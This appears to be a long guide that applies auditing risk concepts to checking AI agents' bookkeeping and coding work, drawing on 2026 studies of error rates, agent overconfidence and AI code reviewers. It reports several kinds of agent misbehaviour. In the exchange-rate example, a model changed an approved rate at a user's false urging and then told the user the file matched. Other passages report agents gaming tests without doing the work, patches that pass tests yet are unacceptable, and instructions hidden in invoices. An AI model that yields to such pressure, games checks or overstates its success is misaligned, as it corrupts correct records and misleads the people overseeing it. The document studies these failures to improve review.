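Better agents seem to make fewer careless mistakes but still misunderstand the work. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tests agents on building financial spreadsheets. Among 12 Claude and GPT agents, misreading or poor professional judgment caused 85% of the erroneous attempts, and faults in building or delivering the spreadsheet caused 13%. For eight agents from other companies, the figures were 52% and 47%. Benchek and colleagues found a similar pattern in 74 failures by the three best models on their bookkeeping tasks. Reasoning errors made up 59% to 79% of each model's failures, and none came from misusing a tool. The models often found the right documents and then applied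 the wrong basis or source.

Neither benchmark measured how often an agent repeats one error across thousands of items. But a misunderstanding is more likely to repeat than a slip. An agent that thinks delivery is always extra will make that mistake on every invoice where the price already includes delivery.

An agent can also spread an error by changing a value that later work depends on. In one test from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a finance worker claimed that the approved dollar-to-euro rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88, and pasted in a line of text as evidence. The company's records gave 0.92 as the approved rate, but GPT-5.6-Sol had a second agent change it anyway, then told the user that the file now matched the live figure. That change would raise the value of a €2,300 invoice from $2,500 to about $2,614, an error of $114. Around 1,320 such invoices would use up the batch's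 performance materiality. A reviewer should also check an agent's corrections, because a mistaken complaint can lead the agent to damage work that was right.

In longer tasks, one error can cause others. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes agents that build on an early mistake, such as a missing filter or a wrong ID, as if it were correct. Their results can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. The FRC, the UK audit regulator, warns accounting firms in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) of "amplification risk", in which later processing magnifies errors that were insignificant at first.

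*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) measured how strongly errors follow one another by labelling each step of agents' work as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, agents got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. When agents operated a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. In 84.1% of the failed runs, the final step looked correct on its own, so a reviewer who checks only the final step would miss most of these failures.

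Part of that jump could come from hard tasks, on which an agent gets many steps wrong for unrelated reasons. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews studies that help to rule this out. In one, which compared repeated runs of the same model on the same task, a tool call was still 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the standard path if the previous call had done so. Such departures aren't always errors, but in a more direct test, a model's later accuracy fell when researchers inserted wrong outputs into its history.

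If errors were independent, an agent with a 3% chance of error per step would complete 100 steps without a mistake about 4.8% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), and most runs would contain a few errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independence as a useful starting assumption that the evidence doesn't confirm. Long runs tend to go either well or very badly, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. The average error per batch could then mislead a reviewer, because most batches would be well below it and a few far above.

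*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) provides the best evidence against worrying about small errors. It tested 19 models on pairs of editing tasks that should cancel out, such as splitting a charity's ledger by type of expense and merging it back in date order. After 20 edits, three of the leading models at the time had damaged an average of 25% of the content. About 80% of the damage across the experiment came from a small number of bad rounds, each of which lowered the score by at least 10 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers concluded that the models were not failing through many small errors.

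Small, unrelated slips were therefore not the main problem in this experiment. But a bad round could still be one small mistake repeated on every line of a ledger, because the score doesn't distinguish that from a single large mistake. The finding supports looking for bursts of errors with a common cause, but it doesn't justify ignoring a $40 difference.

In bookkeeping, uncorrected errors can also build up because each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. Suppose the agent overstates what the company owes its suppliers by $100,000 in one month and makes the same mistake the next month. Each month's error is below the $150,000 performance materiality, but the balance is now wrong by $200,000. A reviewer who looked at each month separately could accept both errors, so the reviewer should also count uncorrected errors from earlier months.

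### When errors have no common unit

Errors in some work, such as code, can't be added up in dollars, so the reviewer needs another way to decide how much error is too much.

One option is to count errors by severity. The team lead might accept no known critical or material errors and at most 20 minor ones, because enough minor errors could together change the decision to release. A count that ignores severity is much less useful. For example, on one task from Benchek and colleagues, a model met 11 of 24 criteria. It noticed a labelling problem worth $2,950 but missed $23,500 of legal fees in the wrong account, the error the task was designed around.

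Severity counts also need a rule for repeated errors. If one faulty function formats prices wrongly on 30 pages, the reviewer should record both the one fault a programmer has to fix and the 30 wrong pages customers see, because counting only the fault would hide how far the error spread.

Another option is to limit how many users the errors can affect. For the online shop with the double discount, the lead might decide that errors in a release may affect no more than 200 customers a week in total. With the same percentages as for the invoices, the working limit is 150 customers, and the reviewer can ignore a cause that affects fewer than 10. Customers are easier to add up than faults but harder than dollars, because one customer may encounter several errors. If one error affects 90 customers and another affects 80, the total could be anywhere from 90 to 170. Unless the reviewer can find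 out how many customers encounter both, it is safer to assume 170. Some errors, such as charging a customer twice, should have a limit of zero.

A weighted score can combine different kinds of errors in a document. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each of 52 kinds of work. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each counted for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lost many points, but changing 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms lost none. They considered a model ready for a kind of work if it still scored at least 98% after 20 edits, which the best model achieved in 11 of the 52. General measures of similarity, including another AI model's judgment, were a poor substitute for these programs. Writing such a program takes too much effort for a single document, but could be worthwhile for an agent that produces the same kind of document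 every day.

Putting a price on each error, as Theodoro and Theodoro did, lets a reviewer total the errors in money again, but the result can depend on the price assigned to a false alarm. In an exploratory test, they added an agent to a set of fixed accounting rules, and it contributed 9 correct findings and 123 false alarms. The combination was cheaper on average only if each false alarm cost less than about R$581. A reviewer who sets limits this way should try several plausible prices to see whether the decision changes.

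None of these substitutes deals with errors that are harmless on their own but serious in combination. Suppose an agent changes the shop's code so that a discount can push an order's total below zero. The checkout rejects negative totals, so the worst result is a failed order. If the agent also removes that check because it seems redundant, those orders go through and the shop pays the customer. A reviewer grading each change separately could call both minor, so changes that affect the same calculation need testing together.

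## Estimating how likely the agent is to be wrong before review

Performance materiality is set at $150,000, so inherent risk for the invoice batch is the chance that the agent's original postings contain more than $150,000 of error before any automated check corrects them. Using this limit is more cautious than using the overall materiality of $200,000.

To use the formula, a reviewer has to put a number on the chance that the agent's work is wrong before review. The features of the work that auditors use to judge inherent risk can help the reviewer choose past results that are a fair guide to the current job.

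### What makes an error more likely

In an appendix, AUASB explains each of the five inherent risk factors in ISA 315. For example, complexity can arise when a company has to calculate the rebates that many suppliers owe it under different terms. Subjectivity and uncertainty are easy to confuse. A matter is subjective if reasonable people could choose different approaches and reach different results, and uncertain if nobody can establish the facts precisely by observation. All five factors have equivalents in agent work.

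| Factor | In an agent's task | In the invoice batch |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The task combines many steps, sources or rules | A discount depends on the whole year's purchases from a supplier |
| Subjectivity | The instructions allow several reasonable results | A consultant's bill could count as training or as IT |
| Change | The model, tools, instructions or inputs are new | A new supplier uses an unfamiliar invoice layout |
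| Uncertainty | Facts the agent needs are missing | The agent has to estimate the cost of work not yet billed |
| Susceptibility to bias or fraud | The agent can score well without doing the work, or an outsider can manipulate it | A supplier hides instructions to the agent in an invoice |

AI agents score well on tests without doing the work often enough that testers look for it. METR is an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it searches its test runs for such cheating, both with software and by hand, and has several people check the runs it flags.

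AUASB also mentions the volume of items and their lack of uniformity. Four thousand invoices are easier to post correctly if they share one layout than if they come in 300, although misreading the shared layout would affect every invoice.

The likelihood and size of an error can offset each other on the spectrum of inherent risk. In AUASB's example, theft of cash from supermarkets is likely, but the shops hold so little cash that the risk is unlikely to rank near the top. A less likely error can rank higher if it would be very large.

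The formula uses only the probability of an error above the limit, so a 2% chance of a $5 million error counts the same as a 2% chance of a $160,000 error. The reviewer therefore has to deal with rare but very large errors separately, as auditors do when they classify something as a significant risk.

Auditors also assess inherent risk separately for each kind of claim in the accounts. For the batch, these claims include that the agent posted every invoice, entered the right amounts and chose the right categories. An agent that copies amounts almost perfectly may still be poor at choosing categories, so a single rating for the agent can hide the part of its work that most needs checking.

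### The record on similar batches

The most direct evidence is how often the same agent has gone wrong on the same kind of work. Suppose the finance team kept the agent's original postings for 20 earlier batches of similar size, and supplier statements and later corrections have since revealed the errors in them. Eight of the batches contained more than $150,000 of error, so the reviewer estimates inherent risk at 8/20, or 40%.

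The count has to use the original postings. If the team had counted the errors left after the automated checks, the 40% would already include the effect of those checks, and multiplying it by control risk would count that effect twice. The estimate may be too low, because it omits errors that nobody has noticed.

Twenty batches are not many. The 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 20 runs from about 19% to 64%. To see how much this matters, suppose there are no automated checks, so control risk is 100%. With a target audit risk of 5%, the acceptable detection risk is:

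0.05 ÷ (0.40 × 1.00) = 12.5%

The same testing leaves an audit risk of 8% if the true inherent risk is 64%, and 2.4% if it is 19%. Narrowing the interval to about 10 percentage points either side would take about 92 batches, or nearly eight years at one batch a month. Even a perfect record would leave considerable doubt, because the interval for 0 out of 20 reaches about 17%.

These intervals also assume that the batches are independent and alike. Forecasters call the past cases used for an estimate a reference class. Adding the agent's other bookkeeping jobs to it would give the reviewer more cases, but less similar ones. The ISA 315 factors help the reviewer judge how similar the cases are. If the new batch includes foreign-currency invoices and the earlier ones had none, the new batch is more complex than its reference class, and 40% is probably too low.

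A model update weakens the agent's record further, because replacing the model is a larger change than most companies make to their accounts department in a year. AUASB requires auditors who want to use findings from earlier audits to establish whether those findings are still relevant and reliable. If circumstances have changed, the auditors may need to ask questions, trace some transactions through the system or do additional work.

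The model also changes often. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A company that posts one batch a month and always uses the latest model would have had two or three batches from Opus 4.5 before switching to Opus 4.6.

The model may change without the user choosing to update it. When Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) were preparing to test models for *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 3.5 Flash was no longer available, and requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash instead. A reviewer who doesn't record the model version with each batch could unknowingly combine results from two models.

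After an update, 40% may no longer be a cautious upper limit, even though newer models are usually better. A new model may interpret an ambiguous instruction differently, which can affect hundreds of invoices.

A reviewer can have the new model post the 20 old batches again in a test ledger and compare the results with the corrected records. Auditors can't have a company's new staff redo last year in the same way. If 3 of the 20 batches now contain more than $150,000 of error, the new estimate is 15%, with an interval of about 3% to 38%. Because both models worked on the same batches, the reviewer can also see which errors disappeared and which are new. The result will be too favourable if someone has rewritten the agent's instructions specifically to fix the errors in those batches.

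### Benchmarks and task length

A company with no record can start from published tests. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that gives the probability of success at each length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

METR's latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR had to add much longer tasks to measure this, because its previous set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Estimates were rough even within that range. For example, Cotra gives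 Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so posting the invoice batch is a task of a few minutes done 4,000 times. It would be a mistake to compare a horizon of one week with the 333 hours that a person would need to check the whole batch, and conclude that the batch is far beyond the agent.

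For work like this, the reviewer needs to know how reliable the agent is on very short tasks, where time horizons are least informative. Horizons shrink quickly as the required success rate rises. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Extending the same curve to 99% gives about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks and the results would depend heavily on the method, so the half-minute figure is only an illustration.

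Length is also a poor guide to difficulty for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes. A reviewer therefore can't assume an invoice that takes a clerk 20 minutes is much riskier than one that takes three.

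An average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near the length at which it succeeds half the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running an agent several times on the same job can show that its results on that job are mixed. But if every run gives the same answer, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the agent always succeeds or always fails.

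The benchmark tasks also differ from ordinary work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria that a computer can check, and agents do worse on messier tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI tests, METR's staff judged none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times Google's. This is one commentator's comparison, and the companies and METR measured these quantities differently, but even a much smaller gap would make a published horizon unsafe to use in the formula.

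Kelly and colleagues tested reliability on easy questions more directly. Their benchmark has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in each group differ only in details such as names, the order of clauses or visual layout. They asked each model every question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four versions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

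If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on every answer, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher because errors cluster on particular questions. In a batch of invoices, the agent therefore probably posts many kinds correctly every time and gets a few kinds wrong repeatedly.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than on text. A reviewer could therefore reasonably assign scanned invoices a higher inherent risk than invoices that arrive as text. The error rates don't transfer to an agent's work, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already failed, and the models had no tools.

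The reviewer needs to know the size and direction of an agent's errors as well as their number, so even a perfectly relevant accuracy figure would not be enough to estimate inherent risk. An agent that posts 97% of invoices correctly makes 120 mistakes in a batch of 4,000. If each mistake overstates costs by $100, the total is $12,000, but if each one duplicates an average invoice, the total is $300,000. Benchmarks are useful for choosing between agents and finding their weak spots. They can also supply a rough first guess at inherent risk, which the reviewer should replace as soon as the agent has a record.

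### Asking the agent

A reviewer could ask the agent how likely it is to have made a material error. This takes little effort and gives an answer specific to the job, but agents have been badly overconfident.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model can predict its own success on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of the model tried to solve each task, and other copies estimated the probability that it would succeed. Some made the estimate before the attempt, having read only the task and the existing code. Others made it afterward, when they could also read the proposed solution. None of the forecasters could run the code. A further group read the solution and was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

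| Model | Actual success | Forecast before the work | Forecast after the work | Forecast after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average forecast was too high by at least 20 percentage points. If a reviewer of the invoice batch accepted an agent's forecast of a 90% chance that the batch has no material error, inherent risk would be 10% instead of 40%. With no automated checks, the acceptable detection risk would rise from 12.5% to 50%, so the reviewer would test much less of the batch because of an overly optimistic forecast.

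A biased forecast can still be useful if it is higher for work that succeeds than for work that fails. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The three models' forecasts scored between 0.51 and 0.58 when made after the work and between 0.53 and 0.64 when made before it, although the models had less information then.

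Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking solution makes the forecaster more confident. In one case, a forecast made before the work gave a 45% chance of success because the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. A forecast made after reading the solution gave 82%, but the solution failed. All three models showed the same pattern, though none of the differences was statistically significant with only 100 tasks. Forecasting earlier did not eliminate overconfidence either, since Gemini's early forecasts averaged 99%.

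Looking for bugs reduced every model's overconfidence. For Claude and Gemini, it lowered the forecasts more on failed solutions than on successful ones, which suggests that the search found real problems, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. For GPT, the forecasts fell by about the same amount whether or not the solution worked. Rescaling GPT's original forecasts to fit the actual results corrected their average more effectively than the bug search did. But rescaling requires past tasks with known results, so a reviewer who uses it still relies on past results.

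Asking several models would not have solved the problem. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Newer models may forecast better, and forecasts about invoices may be less biased than forecasts about hard programming tasks. A reviewer can find out by recording the agent's forecast for each batch and comparing it with the result. Until then, a reviewer can reasonably treat a low forecast as a reason to look harder, but not a high one as a reason to test less.

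### Predictors trained on past results

Researchers can train a predictor on tasks whose results they know, instead of asking an untrained agent for a forecast. The predictor can use the task description, the steps the agent took or the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while producing its output).

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state its confidence at every step of a task. The reward for a stated confidence c was:

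1 − (c − Y)²

Here Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The formula rewards honest estimates. If the true chance of success is 40%, stating 40% scores 0.76 on average, while stating 90% scores 0.51.

Training on recorded attempts raised the AUROC from roughly 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated environments, one of them an online shop. In a separate experiment, the model learned while it worked in one of these environments, and its calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual success) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

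The trained model mainly learned which tasks were hard for it. It could often identify them at its first step, when it had little more than the task description. It was worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. A predictor like this might correctly flag foreign-currency invoices as risky but miss an error on an ordinary one.

Hathidara also tried a much simpler predictor that used only the number of steps the agent had taken and the length of its output. It matched or beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.86, presumably because failed attempts tend to be longer. Many companies already log this information. A reviewer could begin with the invoices that took the agent an unusually large number of steps, though the agent might confidently misread a delivery charge without taking any extra steps.

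A model's activations can reveal more about whether it is wrong. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) compared four predictors for three small open models on command-line, database and Python tasks. Two predictors used the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced, and two used its activations. The table gives the range of results over the nine combinations of model and task.

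| What the predictor used | AUROC (0.5 is guessing) | Calibration error (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall probability of the output | 0.45–0.70 | 0.002–0.112 |
| How those probabilities changed during the attempt | 0.58–0.80 | 0.020–0.107 |
| How activations changed during the attempt | 0.62–0.79 | 0.025–0.109 |
| Activations when the agent chose its actions | 0.65–0.84 | 0.024–0.070 |

One of the activation methods ranked the attempts best in all nine combinations. The highest AUROC was 0.84, which still means that in about one in six pairs of one failed and one successful attempt, the failed attempt gets the higher score.

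A well-calibrated predictor can still be poor at ranking tasks by their risk of failure. The lowest calibration error in the experiment, 0.002, came from a predictor whose AUROC on Python tasks was 0.52, barely better than chance. The agent succeeded on 35.6% of those tasks, so predicting 35.6% for every task would give perfect calibration without identifying which ones would fail.

Few reviewers can use activations today. They need access to the model's internal workings, which companies that sell access to closed models don't normally provide. They also need many past tasks with known results. Mammen and colleagues had between 200 and 1,014 for each kind of task. A model update changes the activations, so the predictor has to be retrained. Its calibration also depends on new work resembling the work it was trained on. A predictor trained on months when the agent posted only domestic invoices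 may give confident, wrong probabilities for foreign ones.

### Ranking work without knowing the probability

A reviewer who has five batches and 20 hours can use risk scores to decide which batches to spend the most time on and which invoices in a batch to read first. The reviewer doesn't need to know what probability each score represents, because halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged. The audit risk formula does require probabilities, since halving inherent risk from 40% to 20% doubles the acceptable detection risk.

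Some scoring systems produce numbers that look like probabilities but aren't. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) rates an agent's actions from 0 to 100 by taking a weighted average of a language model's scores on dimensions such as privacy, fairness and security. Under the paper's sample thresholds, the system approves actions below 30 automatically and sends those above 60 to a person.

A score of 40 on this scale doesn't mean a 40% probability, and the score depends on the weights. Suppose the financial dimension has half the total weight and scores 0.8, and two other dimensions share the rest and score 0.1 each. The result is 45, a medium rating for an action with a serious financial risk. The framework also measures how unevenly the risk is spread, so that users can spot such cases. It is therefore a reasonable way to decide where to look, but its scores can't be used as probabilities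 in the audit risk formula.

To convert scores into probabilities, the reviewer has to compare them with results. Suppose a predictor gave high scores to ten of the 20 earlier batches and low scores to the other ten. Six of the high-scoring batches and two of the low-scoring ones had more than $150,000 of error, so the estimated probabilities of that much error are 60% and 20%. With only ten batches in each group, the 95% intervals run from about 26% to 88% for high scores and from about 3% to 56% for low scores. These intervals overlap so much that the reviewer can't safely use the 20% estimate to reduce testing.

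The reviewer therefore uses 40% for this batch, provided that the model and instructions are the same as for the earlier 20 and the invoices are of similar kinds. If the agent took far more steps than usual, or its own forecast was unusually low, the reviewer has reason to use a figure nearer 64%. A reviewer with no relevant record should set inherent risk at 100%, as some auditors do when they find it too laborious to assess.

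The estimate is also provisional. AUASB requires auditors to revise a risk assessment when later evidence contradicts it, such as larger or more frequent errors than they expected. If the first few dozen invoices contain several duplicates, the reviewer should raise the 40% estimate before deciding how many more to examine.

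## Measuring what automated checks catch

The 40% inherent risk for the invoice batch doesn't account for the automated checks. The risk that they miss an error is control risk. An auditor with no evidence about a company's controls has to assume they catch nothing, and a reviewer of agent work has good reason to do the same.

### Why control risk starts at 100%

PCAOB's *AS 2301*, the standard on how auditors respond to the risks they have assessed, requires auditors to set control risk at the maximum when the necessary controls are missing or ineffective, or when they don't have enough evidence to justify a lower figure. Auditors can usually skip testing controls and examine more of the accounts directly. But they must test controls when direct testing alone would give too little evidence, which can happen when a company creates and stores its records only electronically.

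An auditor who wants to assess control risk as lower has to test both the design of a control and its operation. The design is effective if the control would prevent or catch material errors when people use it as prescribed. If a company sends only invoices above $10,000 to an AI reviewer, the design can't catch an incorrect $40 delivery charge repeated on thousands of small invoices. If the company sends every invoice but someone switches the reviewer off for a week, the control fails in operation even though its design is sound.

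The PCAOB ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually give. Asking people about the control gives the least and is never enough alone. Watching it operate gives more, followed by inspecting its records, and performing the control again gives the most. For an automated check, reading a log of "passed" entries is only inspecting records, so a reviewer who wants the strongest evidence runs the check again on invoices whose correct postings are already known.

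Auditors can't conclude that a control works just because their own tests found no errors in the accounts. If an AI agent posted every entry in a batch correctly, the automated checks had no errors to catch.

### Sixty items and no failures

Auditors often test a control on a sample. They first set a tolerable rate, which is the highest rate of failures to apply the control that they could accept without raising their estimate of control risk. In AS 2315, the PCAOB suggests that a tolerable rate of 5% or less might be reasonable if the auditor plans to rely heavily on the control and has no other tests of it, and 10% or more if the auditor plans to rely on it less.

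In the standard's example, the tolerable rate is 5% and the auditor finds no failures in 60 items. If the control really failed 5% of the time, the chance of such a clean sample would be:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5%. With two or more failures, PCAOB says, the auditor may decide that the risk of a higher rate is unacceptable. This is reasonable because a control that fails 5% of the time would produce two or fewer failures in about 42% of such samples. The example doesn't cover a single failure, but the same control would produce one or none in about 19% of samples, which is above the 5% to 10% risk that PCAOB mentions as a possible limit.

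This test measures how often people or software applied the control, not how often the control catches errors. The PCAOB gives the example of a payment with no evidence of approval, which may still be correct. Conversely, if logs show that the AI reviewer ran on all 60 sampled invoices, it probably ran on at least 95% of the batch, but control risk is still 100% if it approves everything it reads.

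The control risk in the formula depends on how often the checks would stop an error large enough to matter. If an auditor thinks the checks would stop such an error about half the time, PCAOB's appendix puts control risk at 50%. The appendix also assumes that no control is completely effective.

Fixed rules are easier to test than AI reviewers. A rule always gives the same answer to the same input, so a few invoices that trigger each of its conditions can show whether it works. That result holds until someone changes the rule. The PCAOB generally expects automated controls to be less risky if the company also has effective controls over its computer systems. An AI reviewer can approve an invoice on one run and reject the same invoice on the next, so it needs a larger sample.

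### Checks that run without catching errors

A test can pass without showing that a change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents made to speed up software. For most of the fixes that project maintainers accepted, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code. Nine of 30 accepted fixes brought no significant improvement or made performance worse, and nearly half changed the software's behaviour on inputs their tests didn't cover. A reviewer can run the tests on the old code to find those that don't detect the improvement, because a test that does should fail there.

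A check can also measure the wrong thing. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* describes records of 298 web pages whose content had changed between two visits. The length in bytes was identical for 294 of them, so a check that compared lengths would have missed almost 99% of the changes. In the same set of records, 74 readings stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of the tool that collected them. A log could accurately record that each check ran, even though the tool had collected only part of the page.

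The paper proposes making such gaps visible by having every important record include whether the reading was finished, which items the record is based on and what it leaves out. An AI reviewer that opens only the first page of each invoice would then have to record that it hadn't read the rest.

Each type of check has its own gaps.

| Automated check | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
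|---|---|---|
| Schema rule that requires a supplier number and an amount | An invoice with no amount | A $2,500 invoice posted as $25,000 |
| Reconciliation of the ledger with the agent's own list of invoices | An invoice on the list that the agent didn't post | A scanned invoice that the agent never listed |
| Test suite for an online shop's discounts | A coupon that gives no discount | A discount applied twice, if no test uses two coupons |
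| AI reviewer that compares each posting with its invoice | A training bill posted as IT | The same error on another run |

The PCAOB tells auditors to treat controls that work only in combination as a single procedure. The reviewer of the batch can do the same and measure the share of errors that gets past all the checks combined, which is the figure the formula uses.

### Agent code that passes its tests

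Software gives the best evidence on how much a set of checks can miss, because programmers both test and review the same changes. In METR (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by five AI models. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

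METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68% to adjust for this inconsistency. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would not have accepted about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which would be material to almost anyone who relied on them. Others had poor code quality, which would matter to a maintainer who has to work with the code for years but might not matter to someone who needs a script for one afternoon. The agents had only one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor normally gets. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

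METR's "half" is the share of passing patches that are unacceptable. Control risk is the share of unacceptable patches that pass, so it would be a mistake to put METR's figure into the formula as a control risk of 50%. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 60 pass the tests and 30 of those are unacceptable. If the 40 that fail are also unacceptable, the tests missed 30 of 70 bad patches, or 43%. If a better agent gets 90 patches through, half of them again unacceptable, and the 10 that fail are also unacceptable, the tests missed 45 of 55, or 82%.

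Maintainers often reject working code because of requirements that the tests don't cover. In one example from *SWE-Gate* (2026), a change to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, could have passed its functional test and still been incompatible with existing software. The paper's benchmark turns such requirements from maintainers' reviews into separate tests. A finance team could also turn the corrections its accountants keep making into tests.

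Adding tests can also lead to correct work being rejected. OpenAI notes that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because they were written for one particular solution and reject other valid ones. When METR checked a small sample of 27 problems, the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one. A reviewer should still run each automated check on correct work and count the false alarms.

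### How many defects AI reviewers find

AI code reviewers have improved quickly in 2026 but still miss many known defects. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The agents reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug. Claude Opus 5 included the known bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier.

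Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before merging the change (adding it to the project's main code). People discovered the rest only after the merge. The AI also had more trouble with this second group, and the result also depends on how many of its comments someone reads.

| Comments read from Claude Opus 5 | Bugs people had found before merging | Bugs people had found after merging |
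|---|---|---|
| First | 48.3% | 36.2% |
| First three | 71.2% | 55.4% |
| First five | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| First ten | 86.0% | 68.6% |

A team that reads only the first comment therefore has a much weaker check than one that reads five, even with the same model.

Other benchmarks give lower figures. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026) found that review tools identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, found that the best systems caught about a third of 174 known defects, but the strongest models they tested were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini found 33.7% of the defects in their test and, in the test by Yang and colleagues, 33.4% of the bugs discovered after merging. The tasks and methods differed, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that much of the gap between a third and 72% comes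 from newer models and easier bugs.

The share of a tool's comments that are useful is a poor guide to the share of defects it catches. Pereira and colleagues rated 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged it by reading its comments could easily overestimate how many defects it catches. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) compared several AI code reviewers by their decisions on patches with known test results. Only the reviewer that scored highest against known answers accepted passing patches at a clearly different rate from failing ones.

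The reviewer most needs to know the catch rate for material errors, and the evidence on this is somewhat encouraging. In Pereira and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of high-severity defects and 27.0% of medium ones when it criticised and revised its own review. Yang and colleagues also found that agents were better at catching severe bugs. However, agents did worse on large changes, on changes meant to fix another bug, and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines.

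The same agents scored up to 25.5% lower on 800 changes from two private codebases at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and many required knowledge of the company's software to find. An AI that reviews invoices could have similar trouble with a company's own rules, such as counting all courses about software as IT. The researchers advise teams to build a benchmark from their own past bugs, and a finance team could do the same with its corrected invoices.

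### Counting the errors that checks missed

A reviewer can estimate a catch rate from natural errors, meaning errors the agent made in real work. Someone rechecks past work in full, including everything the checks approved, and counts how many of the errors had been caught by the checks.

The finance team has such a record for the 20 earlier invoice batches. Eight of them originally contained more than $150,000 of error. In four of the eight, the checks led to corrections that brought the error below that limit. The other four stayed above it, so control risk is 4/8, or 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 84%.

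With inherent risk at 40% and an audit risk target of 5%, the acceptable detection risk becomes:

0.05 ÷ (0.40 × 0.50) = 25%

With these checks, the reviewer can accept a detection risk of 25%, double the 12.5% acceptable without them. The same testing leaves an audit risk of 8.4% if control risk is really 84%, and 1.6% if it is really 16%.

Multiplying 40% by 50% gives 20%, which is the share of batches that were still materially wrong after the checks (4 of 20). The reviewer could use that figure directly until the team changes the agent or the checks.

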